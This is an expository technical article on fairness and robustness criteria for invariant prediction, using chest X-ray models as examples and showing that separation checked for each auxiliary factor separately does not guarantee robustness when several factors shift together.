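# Invariant prediction with several auxiliary factors: why fairness and robustness guarantees for one nuisance variable do not simply extend to many

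## What does it mean for a prediction to be invariant to an auxiliary factor?

In machine learning, an invariant predictor is a model whose predictions, or whose error rate, stay the same when some variable that ought not to matter changes. The variable may be the background of a photograph, the genre of a film under review or the sex of a patient. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study such models because they want predictions not to depend inappropriately on a person's group, while robustness researchers want a model to stay accurate on data whose statistics differ from those of the training data. Both groups constrain how a prediction may depend on a variable that is neither the input nor the target, and under some conditions their constraints coincide.

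*Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) uses a medical example. A model receives a chest X-ray, the input X, and returns f(X), its estimate of the probability that the patient has pneumonia, the target Y. The patient's sex, V1, also affects the image. Sex is an auxiliary factor, meaning a variable other than the target that affects the input or correlates with the target. Let V2 be a second factor, the type of scanner that took the picture. We assume that neither sex nor scanner type causes pneumonia. Both may still correlate with it in a particular hospital's records, and a model trained on those records can infer the sex or scanner type from the image and use that to predict pneumonia instead of using the appearance of the lungs.

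Neural networks are quite capable of this. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, trained networks to recognize patient attributes from a single X-ray. For sex they reached an AUROC of 0.96, and for age and body mass index at least 0.90. (The AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

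### Causal graphs and d-separation

To say when a model should ignore sex or scanner, we need to describe how these variables come to be related. The usual tool is a causal graph, in which each variable is a point and an arrow from one point to another means that the first variable helps determine the second. The arrows never form a loop. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) show in *Causal Inference in Statistics* that we can work out from the graph alone which variables must be independent, without knowing how strong any influence is.

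In the simplest case, a chain, school funding affects exam scores and exam scores affect college admissions, so funding and admissions correlate. Among schools with the same scores, however, funding gives no further information about admissions. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases where it has one given value. A common cause behaves the same way. Hot weather increases both ice cream sales and violent crime, so the two correlate, but the correlation disappears among days with the same temperature.

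A collider, a variable with two causes, behaves in the opposite way. Toss two fair coins, A and B, and let C = 1 if at least one of them lands heads. The coins are independent, so the chance that A is heads is 1/2 whatever B shows. Suppose now that C = 1. This rules out tails-tails and leaves three equally likely outcomes, in two of which A is heads, so the chance rises to 2/3. If B is heads, two outcomes remain and A is heads in one of them:

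P(A = heads | B = heads, C = 1) = 1/2.

If B is tails, A must be the coin that made C equal 1:

P(A = heads | B = tails, C = 1) = 1.

So the coins are dependent given C, even though neither affects the other. Indirect evidence about C also makes them dependent. In an example from Pearl and colleagues, a bell rings when C = 1, and a witness falsely reports a ring half the time when the bell is silent. If the witness reports a ring, the probability that A is heads is 4/7. It drops to 1/2 if we also learn that B is heads, and rises to 2/3 if we learn that B is tails.

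d-separation (the d stands for "directional") combines these cases into one rule, which Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) state compactly in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*. A path between two variables is any unbroken sequence of arrows, whichever way they point. Conditioning on a set S of variables closes a path if S contains the middle variable of a chain or common cause on that path. A collider also closes a path, unless S contains the collider or one of its descendants. If every path between two variables is closed, they are independent given S. An open path normally means dependence, though the dependence along two open paths can in principle cancel exactly.

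For the X-ray, let X* stand for the image features that pneumonia itself produces. The graph then has the arrows Y → X* → X, V1 → X and V2 → X. It also has two spurious paths, drawn as the double-headed arrows V1 ↔ Y and V2 ↔ Y, each standing for a correlation in which neither variable causes the other. Such a correlation can come from a hidden common cause or from selection. An emergency department is a hidden common cause if it has its own scanner and its patients are more often seriously ill. Selection creates a correlation when the chance that a case enters the dataset depends on both the factor and the target. Membership in the dataset is then a collider, and everyone who analyses the dataset has already conditioned on it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, illustrate this with a collection restricted to films with at least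 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies attract that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating will correlate in the collection.

In the X-ray graph, conditioning on the diagnosis closes the path between X* and sex that runs through Y. The path through X was already closed because X is a collider. Among patients with the same diagnosis, therefore, the features that pneumonia produces carry no information about sex. Conditioning on the diagnosis can have the opposite effect on sex and scanner. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a tutorial on the blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, treats the heads of double-headed arrows like any others, so the diagnosis is a collider on the path V1 ↔ Y ↔ V2. Sex and scanner may therefore be unrelated in the hospital as a whole but dependent among its pneumonia patients. This complication cannot arise with a single factor.

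### Causal and anti-causal prediction

The arrow in this graph runs from the target to the input because the disease changes the lungs, and the lungs change the picture. The model predicts the cause from its effect. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) named this anti-causal prediction in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. They gave handwriting as an example, since a person first intends to write a 7 and the intention then produces the image. In causal prediction the input causes the target, as when the text of a product review leads readers to vote it helpful. Veitch and colleagues describe a model that predicts the number of these votes from the text.

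It is not always obvious whether a task is causal or anti-causal. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Photographs of skin lesions can be used in either kind of task. If the label is a diagnosis from a biopsy, editing the photograph would not have changed it, so the task is anti-causal. If the label is a doctor's verdict of "benign" or "suspicious" from looking at the lesion, editing could have changed it, so the task is causal.

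The pneumonia example is hard to classify by this test. Makar and D'Amour argue, reasonably, that the disease causes what appears on the X-ray. But their experiments use CheXpert, a public dataset of about 224,000 chest X-rays, and according to *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), software extracted its labels from radiologists' reports. A report is partly an effect of the image. It may also rest on blood tests and other findings, as Castro and colleagues point out, so the causal direction depends on how the radiologists worked. Treating the task as anti-causal assumes that the recorded label is a good stand-in for the disease. This assumption matters because the criteria for invariance have different consequences in the two directions.

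### Core features, shortcuts and distribution shift

The features X* in the graph are the core features, the part of the input whose relation to the target stays the same across all the distributions under consideration. Formally,

X* = e(X), with P(X* | Y) the same in every distribution.

The function e exists by assumption, but nobody knows it in advance. The assumption holds only if the target's effect on the input can be recovered without knowing the auxiliary factor. This is plausible for pneumonia and sex, but Makar and D'Amour give a case where it fails. Heart conditions look very different in the electrocardiograms of children and adults, so age and disease interact in producing the signal.

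A shortcut is a feature s(X) of the input that carries an auxiliary factor and predicts the target only while factor and target correlate:

P(Y | s(X)) ≠ P(Y) in training, but P(Y | s(X)) = P(Y) once V and Y are independent.

If most of a hospital's pneumonia patients were women, breast tissue on an X-ray would be a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. A model may prefer such a feature even when the core features would suffice. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, attribute this to shortcuts being easy to represent. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that the core features are sometimes noisier than the shortcut.

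Whether a correlation is "spurious" depends on the task and on where the model will be used. The survey's example is a classifier that relies on the background to separate land birds from water birds. If the task were to classify habitats, the relevant feature would be the background, not the bird. Age is a similar case in medicine. Older adults generally have a higher risk of pneumonia, and Jabbour and colleagues note that a model may perform better if it learns a correlation that holds across populations.

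Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learns from and the data it later meets:

P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y).

With no limit on the difference, nothing learned in training need be of any use. Theorists therefore fix a family of possible test distributions. The one that Makar and D'Amour use contains every distribution of the form

Q = P(X | X*, V) · P(X* | Y) · P(Y) · Q(V | Y).

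The distributions in the family differ only in the last factor, which is how often each value of V occurs among the sick and among the healthy. Across hospitals, the disease looks the same and is equally common, and a given sex or scanner affects images in the same way. The family includes the balanced distribution P°, in which V and Y are independent. A hospital with a new type of scanner lies outside the family, as does one where pneumonia is twice as common, although the definitions extend to the second case with some reweighting.

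Suppose that half the patients in the training data have pneumonia, and that 90% of the pneumonia patients are women and 90% of the healthy patients are men. A model that uses sex alone, diagnosing pneumonia in every woman and no man, is wrong for only 10% of these patients. Its error rate is always the share of patients who are healthy women or men with pneumonia, so it rises to 50% in a hospital where sex and pneumonia are unrelated, and to 90% in one where the correlation is reversed.

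Makar and D'Amour built the same 90% agreement into their training data, with pneumonia in 30% of cases, by discarding images of women without the disease. They then made six test sets, with agreement ranging from 95% down to 10%. A rule based on sex alone would misclassify 5% of the first set and 90% of the last. A network also uses the lungs, so it may not fail as badly, but the pattern was similar. Their unconstrained network did better than the constrained ones at the training correlation, but it got worse quickly as the correlation weakened and then reversed.

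### Risk invariance, separation and independence

The risk of a model on a distribution Q is its expected loss there, R_Q(f) = E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where ℓ measures how bad a prediction is. Risk invariance means that the risk is the same on every distribution in the stated family:

R_Q(f) = R_Q′(f) for all Q and Q′ in the family.

An invariant model performs equally well however sex and pneumonia are correlated. The sex-only model is far from invariant, since its error ranges from 0 to 100% across the family of distributions. A model that uses only core features is invariant.

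The criteria from the fairness literature concern the predictions, and one can check them on a single distribution. Separation requires

f(X) ⊥ V | Y,

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Among patients who have pneumonia, men and women receive the same distribution of predictions, and likewise among patients who do not. Its usual measured form is equalized odds, which for a probability f(X) compares the average prediction for men and women within each diagnosis. The independence criterion drops the condition on the diagnosis:

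f(X) ⊥ V.

Men and women then receive the same distribution of predictions overall, and the usual measured form, demographic parity, compares the overall averages.

When the factor and the target are correlated, a model can satisfy separation and still violate the independence criterion. In the hospital with 90% agreement, a model that always gives the correct diagnosis satisfies separation, since everyone with the same diagnosis gets the same prediction. But it predicts pneumonia for 90% of the women and 10% of the men, which violates the independence criterion. It could satisfy that criterion only by misdiagnosing some patients. Makar and D'Amour prove that for anti-causal tasks of this kind, separation implies risk invariance, whereas the independence criterion conflicts with the best risk-invariant model on every distribution in the family except the balanced one.

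Baer and colleagues object to separation as a universal standard of fairness. They call equalized odds misleading, partly because its appeal rests on the idea that a perfect classifier should satisfy it, which is less persuasive when the target is a continuous quantity that no model predicts perfectly. They would rather ask what information a prediction uses. Their objection does not affect the connection between separation and robustness.

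Veitch and colleagues define a more literal kind of invariance, called counterfactual invariance, which requires that the prediction for an individual case would have been the same had the factor taken another value, with all else fixed. No dataset contains the X-ray that a male patient would have had as a woman, so researchers cannot check this directly. In anti-causal tasks, counterfactual invariance implies separation, which they can check, but a predictor can satisfy separation without being counterfactually invariant.

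A program that returns 0.5 for every X-ray satisfies all of these properties, so they don't by themselves make a model useful. The aim is therefore to find the model with the lowest risk among the invariant ones. With two factors, we can require either separation for sex and for scanner individually, or joint separation, f(X) ⊥ (V1, V2) | Y, which is stronger because it covers every combination of sex and scanner.

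### Recorded and unrecorded factors

Measuring separation requires knowing the value of V for each case. Makar and colleagues assume that these labels exist for the training data, often as metadata, but may not be available when the model is in use. A recorded factor is one that has such labels. Sex is usually recorded, and scanner type is recorded in some collections.

A model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, can fail to be invariant to chest drains, the tubes used to treat it, which are plainly visible on an X-ray. If the model learns to find drains, it will miss patients who have not yet been treated, who most need a diagnosis. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Yet the large public collections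 did not come with drain labels. According to *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, two data science students with no experience of medical imaging went through CheXpert images until they had found 300 with both a pneumothorax and a drain. For the NIH-CXR14 collection, non-experts labelled the positive cases and a neural network labelled the negative ones. When Pedersen and colleagues looked at five of the images, they found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". Five images are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a factor can have a label and still be only partly recorded. The drain also has a different position in the causal graph from sex or scanner, because the disease leads to the treatment.

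Sometimes nobody knows what the unrecorded factor is. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) reports that pneumonia models picked up biases specific to a hospital system, but the researchers could not fully assess which factors were responsible without more detail on the patients.

Real data contain several factors at once. An X-ray, for example, reflects the patient's body, the machine and the course of treatment, and any of these may be related to the diagnosis. In the PadChest collection from a hospital in Alicante, Pedersen and colleagues counted 29 cases of pneumothorax among the training images from one make of scanner and 219 among a nearly equal number from another, or about 8 and 64 per 10,000. The rate differs less by sex, at about 27 per 10,000 for women and 45 for men. Rates of enlarged heart are similar for the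 two scanners, at 8.7% and 9.3%, so whether the scanner creates a spurious association depends on the disease being predicted. Images from the scanner with fewer pneumothorax cases also have a letter "R" in the corner. The collection records the make of the scanner but does not label the letter, and a model could rely on either the letter or the scanner's characteristic noise.

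## What is guaranteed when there is only one auxiliary factor?

If we drop the scanner from the pneumonia example, the patient's sex V is the only auxiliary factor. V is 1 for women and 0 for men, and Y = 1 means pneumonia. Makar and D'Amour assume the anti-causal graph described above, with core features X* that can be recovered from the image. Only P(V | Y) changes across their family of test distributions, so the distribution of images within each group (patients who share a diagnosis and a sex) stays the same.

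To learn a good model from the training data, one more condition is necessary. Overlap means that every combination of diagnosis and sex that can occur at test time also occurs in training:

if P(Y = y) · P(V = v) > 0, then P(Y = y, V = v) > 0.

If the training records contained no men with pneumonia, they would give no evidence of how a model behaves on such men.

### Separation implies risk invariance

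Let r(y, v) be the average loss of the model f in one group:

r(y, v) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | Y = y, V = v].

The images in each group look the same throughout the family, so r(y, v) does not depend on the test distribution Q. Only the sizes of the groups change, and the risk is an average of the four group risks, weighted by size:

R_Q(f) = Σ_y P(y) · [Q(V = 0 | y) · r(y, 0) + Q(V = 1 | y) · r(y, 1)].

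Now suppose that f satisfies separation. Men and women with the same diagnosis then receive the same distribution of predictions and therefore have the same average loss, r(y, 0) = r(y, 1) = r(y). The shares of men and women within a diagnosis add up to 1, so

R_Q(f) = Σ_y P(y) · r(y).

Q no longer appears, which proves the claim. The proof requires only that the distribution of images within each group stay the same, and it does not use X*.

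A similar calculation in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for testing models on data from changing sources, covers the whole distribution of predictions. Under separation, this distribution depends only on the model's predictions for patients with each diagnosis and on how common each diagnosis is. If pneumonia becomes more frequent, the risk changes only through the weights P(y). *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that a classifier that satisfies equalized odds in training still satisfies it after any change in how common the disease is among men and among women, again provided that patients of each sex and diagnosis look the same as before.

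The converse is false, since a model can have the same risk on every distribution in the family and still violate separation. The shares of women among the sick and among the healthy can vary separately, so risk invariance forces r(y, 0) = r(y, 1) for each diagnosis. This means that women and men with the same diagnosis have the same average loss, but separation requires them to have the same distribution of predictions. Suppose a model gives every woman with pneumonia a probability of 0.6, and gives half the men with pneumonia 0.9 and the other half 0.4. Under the logistic loss, a sick patient with prediction p contributes −ln p. The average is 0.51 for both the women and the men, because 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6². If the model gives all healthy patients the same prediction, it is risk invariant. Yet a doctor who treats everyone above 0.5 would treat all of the sick women and only half of the sick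 men. Risk invariance does imply separation when the model answers only yes or no and its loss is its error rate, since the error rate for each diagnosis and sex then determines the whole distribution of answers in that group.

### The best invariant predictor

Makar and D'Amour also identify the model with the lowest risk among all the risk-invariant ones. It is

f*(X) = E[Y | X*],

the probability of pneumonia given the core features, calculated on the balanced distribution P°. On P° a patient's sex carries no information about the diagnosis. Once we know X*, the rest of the image therefore adds nothing, and no predictor of any kind has a lower risk on P° than f*. The risk of f* is also the same on every distribution in the family, because X* and Y keep their joint distribution. A risk-invariant rival that did better anywhere would have to do better on P° as well, which is impossible. Finally,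 f* satisfies separation, because conditioning on the diagnosis closes the path between X* and sex.

In the hospital example, half the patients have pneumonia and sex agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of cases. Let X* be a cloudy patch that appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. The most accurate rule for this hospital uses sex alone, because a woman without a patch is still more likely to be sick than healthy, by 9 to 4, and a man with a patch is more likely to be healthy by the same ratio. A predictor that uses only the patch has an error rate of 20%, twice that of the sex-only rule, but its error rate is the same for every distribution in the family. Separation therefore reduces accuracy on the training distribution, and Makar and D'Amour treat the supposed conflict between fairness and performance as a question of which distributions we care about. If the model must have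 the same risk across the whole family, the best one also satisfies separation.

The independence criterion does not fit in the same way. The average prediction of f* for one sex is

E[f* | V = v] = Σ_y E[f* | Y = y] · P(y | v).

For any useful model, the averages on the right differ between the sick and the healthy. When sex and disease are correlated, the overall averages for women and men weight these two averages differently, so they differ too. In the example, f* is 0.8 with a patch and 0.2 without, so it averages 0.68 among the sick and 0.32 among the healthy. Its overall average is about 0.64 for women and 0.36 for men. The two are equal only on the balanced distribution.

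Forcing a classifier to predict the disease equally often for both sexes, known as demographic parity, can make it much less accurate. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) use a known bound: if a yes-or-no classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates for the two sexes must add up to at least the difference in disease prevalence between them. In the example this difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the two error rates average at least 40%.

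Parikh and colleagues also stress a drawback of separation, that predictions no longer match the actual rates of disease within each sex. In the example, f* gives 0.8 to anyone with a patch, but in the training hospital 97% of the women with a patch have pneumonia and only 31% of the men with one do. A doctor who knows the patient's sex and expects the hospital's correlation to last has good reason to want a different prediction.

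### Weights and the maximum mean discrepancy

Nobody can compute f* directly, because the function e is unknown. Makar and colleagues approach it by making the training data resemble the balanced distribution. Each case gets the weight

u(y, v) = P(y) · P(v) / P(y, v).

Weighting a group's average loss by u replaces its actual share P(y, v) with P(y) · P(v), the share it would have if sex and disease were independent:

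Σ P(y, v) · u(y, v) · r(y, v) = Σ P(y) · P(v) · r(y, v) = R_P°(f).

In Makar and D'Amour's training data, men with pneumonia make up 3% of the cases and get a weight of 6.6, while women with pneumonia make up 27% and get a weight of about 0.38. Overlap keeps the denominator above zero, but a very rare group still gets a very large weight, and this problem grows with the number of factors.

With unlimited data, the weights would be enough. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) tested balancing on images of handwritten digits with added red or blue noise. The network had to classify each digit as small or large, and the noise colour correlated with the answer. A network trained on the correlated data fell from 94% accuracy to 72% when the correlation was removed, and to 38% in its worst group. One trained on a balanced subsample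 scored 88% on the uncorrelated images and 84% in its worst group.

With limited data, however, a few heavily weighted cases make the results erratic. Makar and colleagues therefore add a penalty. They split the network into a representation φ(X), the list of numbers it computes from the image, and a final step h that turns the list into a prediction. On the balanced distribution X* is independent of sex, so a representation containing only core features would have the same distribution for men and women. The penalty measures how far the two distributions differ, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

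MMD(P, P′) = sup over ω in Ω of (E_P[ω] − E_P′[ω]).

Here Ω is a collection of test functions, and the MMD is the largest difference in averages that any of them can produce. If Ω is rich enough, the MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. In practice there is no need to search through the functions. A kernel k measures the similarity of two representations, from 1 if they coincide down towards 0 if they are far apart, and then

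MMD² = average k between two women + average k between two men − 2 · average k between a woman and a man.

Training minimizes

Σ u_i · ℓ(h(φ(x_i)), y_i) + α · MMD²,

where the MMD uses the weights too and α sets the strength of the penalty. To choose α, Makar and colleagues discard every setting whose MMD on held-out data differs significantly from zero, and from the rest take the one that predicts best.

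They also prove that if the MMD on P° is at most τ, the risk on any distribution in the family exceeds the risk on P° by less than 2τ. One condition is that the representation determines the correct label exactly, which is a strong assumption for medical images. A second argument is that the penalty makes learning more efficient. In a linear model, it limits the weight on the direction in which the average images of men and women differ, leaving fewer wrong models to choose from. This should help even when the training data are already balanced. It did help in an experiment with land birds and water birds on clean backgrounds, but with noisier background photographs no method was clearly ahead.

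The weights are essential to the penalty. In the unweighted data X* correlates with sex through the disease, so a penalty that pushes the unweighted distributions together excludes f* itself. It enforces demographic parity. The other consistent option is to leave out the weights and compute a separate MMD within each diagnosis:

α · [MMD²(sick women, sick men) + MMD²(healthy women, healthy men)].

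This enforces separation directly, and in theory it should work just as well.

### The chest X-ray experiment

Makar and D'Amour compared these options on CheXpert. They kept patients with pneumonia and patients with no findings, and left out those with other lung conditions that can look like pneumonia. This gave them 21,232 X-ray studies. They trained the same type of network in four ways: without a penalty, with the unweighted penalty, with the penalty inside each diagnosis, and with the weights plus the weighted penalty. They evaluated each model on the six test sets described earlier.

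The weighted penalty gave the most stable model. It did better than the unpenalized network on the test sets furthest from the training correlation, and had a smaller spread in loss across the six sets and a smaller violation of equalized odds. The network with the unweighted penalty depended on sex in the opposite direction. Most of the women in the training data were sick, so the network had to lower its predictions for women to give men and women the same average prediction.

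The penalty computed separately within each diagnosis did worse than theory suggests, and Makar and D'Amour attribute this to splitting the data into small groups. The network trains on batches of 64 images. On average, a batch contains about 19 patients with pneumonia, of whom only two are men, and two images provide very little information about a distribution. The penalty's value in training was a poor predictor of its value on test data. The weighted version compares all the women in the batch (about 22) with all the men (about 42). The shortage still affects it, because each of the two sick men now counts 6.6 times, and with a more extreme skew the weights could become the greater source of noise. Makar and D'Amour suggest checking whether the within-diagnosis penalty has similar values on training and validation data, and switching to the weighted version if it does not.

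The error bars come from resampling the test set, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the networks were retrained. Stability on the six test sets is also a weaker property than risk invariance over the whole family. All six sets have the same agreement among the sick as among the healthy, so a set with more women among the sick has fewer among the healthy. A model that did worse on women with either diagnosis could therefore still have a flat curve.

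Makar and colleagues had earlier run a very similar experiment five times with different splits of the data. The average AUROC was as follows.

| Training method | Same correlation as in training | No correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and weighted penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty within each diagnosis | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Unweighted penalty | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |

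The full method did best once the correlation was gone, but it was not invariant. A model that satisfied separation would have the same AUROC in both columns, because its predictions for the sick and for the healthy would each have the same distribution in both. The full method's AUROC fell by 0.10, whereas with the penalty within each diagnosis it fell by only 0.02, from a lower starting point. Ordinary training had a standard error above 0.06, so its low score in the first column may be partly due to chance.

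The trouble seems to come from estimating the penalty by slicing, because Parikh and colleagues enforced the same condition successfully with normalizing flows. On two CheXpert tasks, detecting fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart, their method reduced the equalized-odds gap between the sexes from about 0.10 to 0.02 or less and lowered AUROC by about 0.01. Aligning men and women overall, without regard to diagnosis, left a gap of 0.05. The contrast was much sharper on the tabular Dutch dataset. Overall alignment raised the gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71, while alignment within each outcome class gave a gap of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.89. None of the methods removed the sensitive attribute completely. On the X-rays, a separate classifier could still recover the patient's sex from the aligned representations with an AUROC of more than 0.6.

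### Counterfactual invariance

Separation compares populations, whereas the counterfactual invariance of Veitch and colleagues concerns each individual case. In symbols, it requires

f(X(v)) = f(X(v′)) for all values v and v′,

where X(v) is the image the patient would have had if their sex had been v. Such a predictor can use only the part of the input that V does not affect, so d-separation tells us which independence it must satisfy. In the anti-causal graph this is separation, as mentioned earlier, but in the causal direction the answer depends on where the correlation comes from. Suppose that the text of a review determines how helpful readers find it, and that the product category V influences the wording. If a hidden common cause links V and Y, then Y is a collider on the path X* → Y ↔ V, and the predictor must satisfy the independence criterion f(X) ⊥ V. If the correlation comes only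 from selection, and V is related to helpfulness in no other way, conditioning on Y closes the path and the predictor must satisfy separation.

A penalty that suits one causal structure can therefore worsen performance in another. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a method enforcing the wrong invariance did worse than ordinary training on an anti-causal image task.

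How much does it mean if a model passes the right independence test? For counterfactual invariance, very little. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show this with just two binary variables. Applied to the X-ray model, their example works as follows. Among patients with the same diagnosis, let half be such that the model would answer yes if they were women and no if they were men, and let the other half be the reverse. Half of the women and half of the men then get a yes, and separation holds perfectly. Yet for every single patient the answer would have been different had they been of the other sex. The same data could equally come from a model whose answers never depend on sex. The share of patients whose answer would stay the same can be anything from 0 to 1, and no independence test narrows it down. (The frequency of the answers can. If 90% of both sexes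 get a no, the answer must stay the same for at least 80% of patients.)

Fawkes and Evans prove that when all variables are discrete, the only counterfactually invariant functions in almost all causal models are those that depend only on variables V does not affect. If sex influences every variable the model receives, only a constant prediction is invariant. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, like a line in a plane. They can still occur in practice, because the way a disease shows up in an image is not drawn at random from all conceivable mechanisms. But the function e that recovers X* from an image affected by sex is such an exception, so anyone who relies on it has to justify it from knowledge of the disease.

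The proof of risk invariance still holds, because it uses only separation. But an equalized-odds test can support a claim about average performance across hospitals, not a claim that a patient's sex made no difference to their own prediction. Makar and D'Amour use risk invariance partly to avoid having to specify what an X-ray of the same person would look like if their sex were different.

### Where the guarantee stops

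Only part of the theory fails in the earlier electrocardiogram example, where heart disease looks different in children and adults. Separation still implies risk invariance as long as the signals from each group (sick children, healthy children, sick adults and healthy adults) do not change. But the description of the best invariant predictor no longer holds, because the signal of the disease cannot be read without knowing the patient's age. A good model might have to infer the age from the recording and use it. If the disease is harder to detect in children, a model can satisfy separation only by making its predictions for adults less informative.

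In an extreme case from Veitch and colleagues, an image contains a certain mark only if the patient is both sick and a woman. The mark proves illness in every hospital, however sex and disease are correlated. But it would vanish if the patient were a man, so a counterfactually invariant model has to ignore it, and if the image contains nothing else, the model can only output a constant. A model that uses the mark does better on every distribution that includes sick women, so invariance reduces accuracy on all of them. With recoverable core features, it did so only near the training correlation.

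Weighting alone also fails when the target and the auxiliary factor interact. In another version of their digit experiment, Schrouff and colleagues coloured the noise blue if the digit was large or the auxiliary factor was 1, and red otherwise. Balancing makes the factor independent of the digit, but red noise still appears only on small digits. The network trained on balanced data reached 90% accuracy on images coloured this way and 67% on images without this interaction, and in the worst group it got every image wrong. Adding a moderate penalty within each target class markedly improved accuracy in the worst group.

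A less visible failure occurs when the target label is too coarse. Parikh and colleagues consider a disease that tends to be more severe in one group of patients than in the other. Severity is then a core feature that still correlates with the group after conditioning on the diagnosis, so the assumed graph is wrong. Enforcing separation makes the model represent a severe case in one group the same way as a milder case in the other. If a new hospital sees patients at a different stage of the disease, the images within each group change, so the hospital falls outside the family the proof covers.

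The published method handles one binary factor. For a factor with m values, Makar and colleagues propose either a separate MMD for every pair of values, m(m − 1)/2 in all, or a different measure of dependence that can handle many values at once. Sex and scanner type could be combined into one factor with four values, which would need six pairwise MMDs.

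## Is it enough to satisfy the criterion for each factor separately?

Treating sex and scanner type as one factor with four values is more than a convenience. The proof that separation implies risk invariance never uses the fact that V is a single variable, so it also covers a whole list of factors, V = (V1, …, Vk). The weighted average of group risks that Makar and D'Amour use just has more terms, one for each combination of values v = (v1, …, vk):

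R_Q(f) = Σ_y P(y) · Σ_v Q(v | y) · r(y, v).

Under joint separation, f(X) ⊥ (V1, …, Vk) | Y, the average loss r(y, v) for a given y is the same for every combination v of factor values, so Q drops out as before.

This holds for any change in P(V1, …, Vk | Y). A new hospital may have more female patients, use newer scanners and tend to send women to one particular machine. Even with all three changes at once, the risk stays the same as long as the distribution of images within each group does.

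With several factors, f*(X) = E[Y | X*] is also still the best invariant predictor. It satisfies joint separation because conditioning on the diagnosis makes X* independent of sex and scanner together, even if it makes sex and scanner dependent on each other.

For a yes-or-no model with the error rate as its loss, risk invariance implied separation in the single-factor case. With several factors it implies joint separation, because Q can put almost all the patients with a given diagnosis into any one combination of factor values. Any test weaker than joint separation must therefore pass some models whose error rate changes from one hospital to the next.

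### A model that passes both separate checks

Let V1 and V2 be factors that each equal 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, independently of each other and of the target. Suppose a yes-or-no model is wrong exactly when V1 = V2. Its error rates, which are the same for sick and healthy people, are as follows.

| | V2 = 0 | V2 = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 = 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| V1 = 1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
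| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Within each diagnosis, the model's error rate is 50% at both values of V1 and at both values of V2. It therefore satisfies separation exactly for each factor on its own, but violates joint separation as badly as a model can.

Now move the model to a hospital where V1 equals 1 with probability a and V2 equals 1 with probability b, still independently. The model is wrong when both are 1 or both are 0, so

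error = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1/2 + 2(a − 1/2)(b − 1/2).

The second form shows that the error differs from 50% by twice the product of the two shifts, so the error is 50% when either shift is zero.

| a | b | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 18% |

An engineer who tests the model on a different mix of V1 and then on a different mix of V2 sees no change either time. Guarantees against a shift in each factor alone therefore do not guarantee robustness when both shift together.

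This result is consistent with the single-factor theorem. Separation for V1 protects against changes in P(V1 | Y) only if the mix of images within each V1 group stays the same, including how often V2 equals 1. When b rises to 0.9, the error rate becomes 90% among patients with V1 = 1 and 10% among those with V1 = 0. The model then no longer satisfies separation for V1, so a later change in P(V1 | Y) can raise its overall error rate.

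The error rate can change even when both factors keep their 50:50 split, because it always equals P(V1 = V2). Suppose women and the new scanner are coded with one value, and men and the old scanner with the other. If a hospital sends 80% of its women to the new scanner and 80% of its men to the old one, the model is wrong for 80% of patients. Both separate checks would still pass there, because the error rate is 80% for women, for men and for each scanner.

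A model accurate enough to deploy can have the same defect. Suppose its error rate is 18% when V1 = V2 and 2% otherwise. The average is 10% and the model passes both separate checks, but at a = b = 0.9 the error rises to about 15%. Checking the factors in pairs is not enough in general either. With three fair, independent factors, a model that errs when an odd number of them equal 1 passes every check on a single factor or a pair. Its error stays at 50% unless the probabilities of all three factors shift, and it reaches about 76% when each factor equals 1 with probability 0.9.

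These examples all depend on an interaction between the factors. Suppose instead that, within each diagnosis, the factors are independent and the loss is the sum of a term for V1 and a term for V2. If the average loss is the same at both values of V1, the V1 term must be constant, and the same reasoning applies to V2. The separate checks are then enough for risk invariance. But ordinary training does not ensure that a neural network's loss has this additive form.

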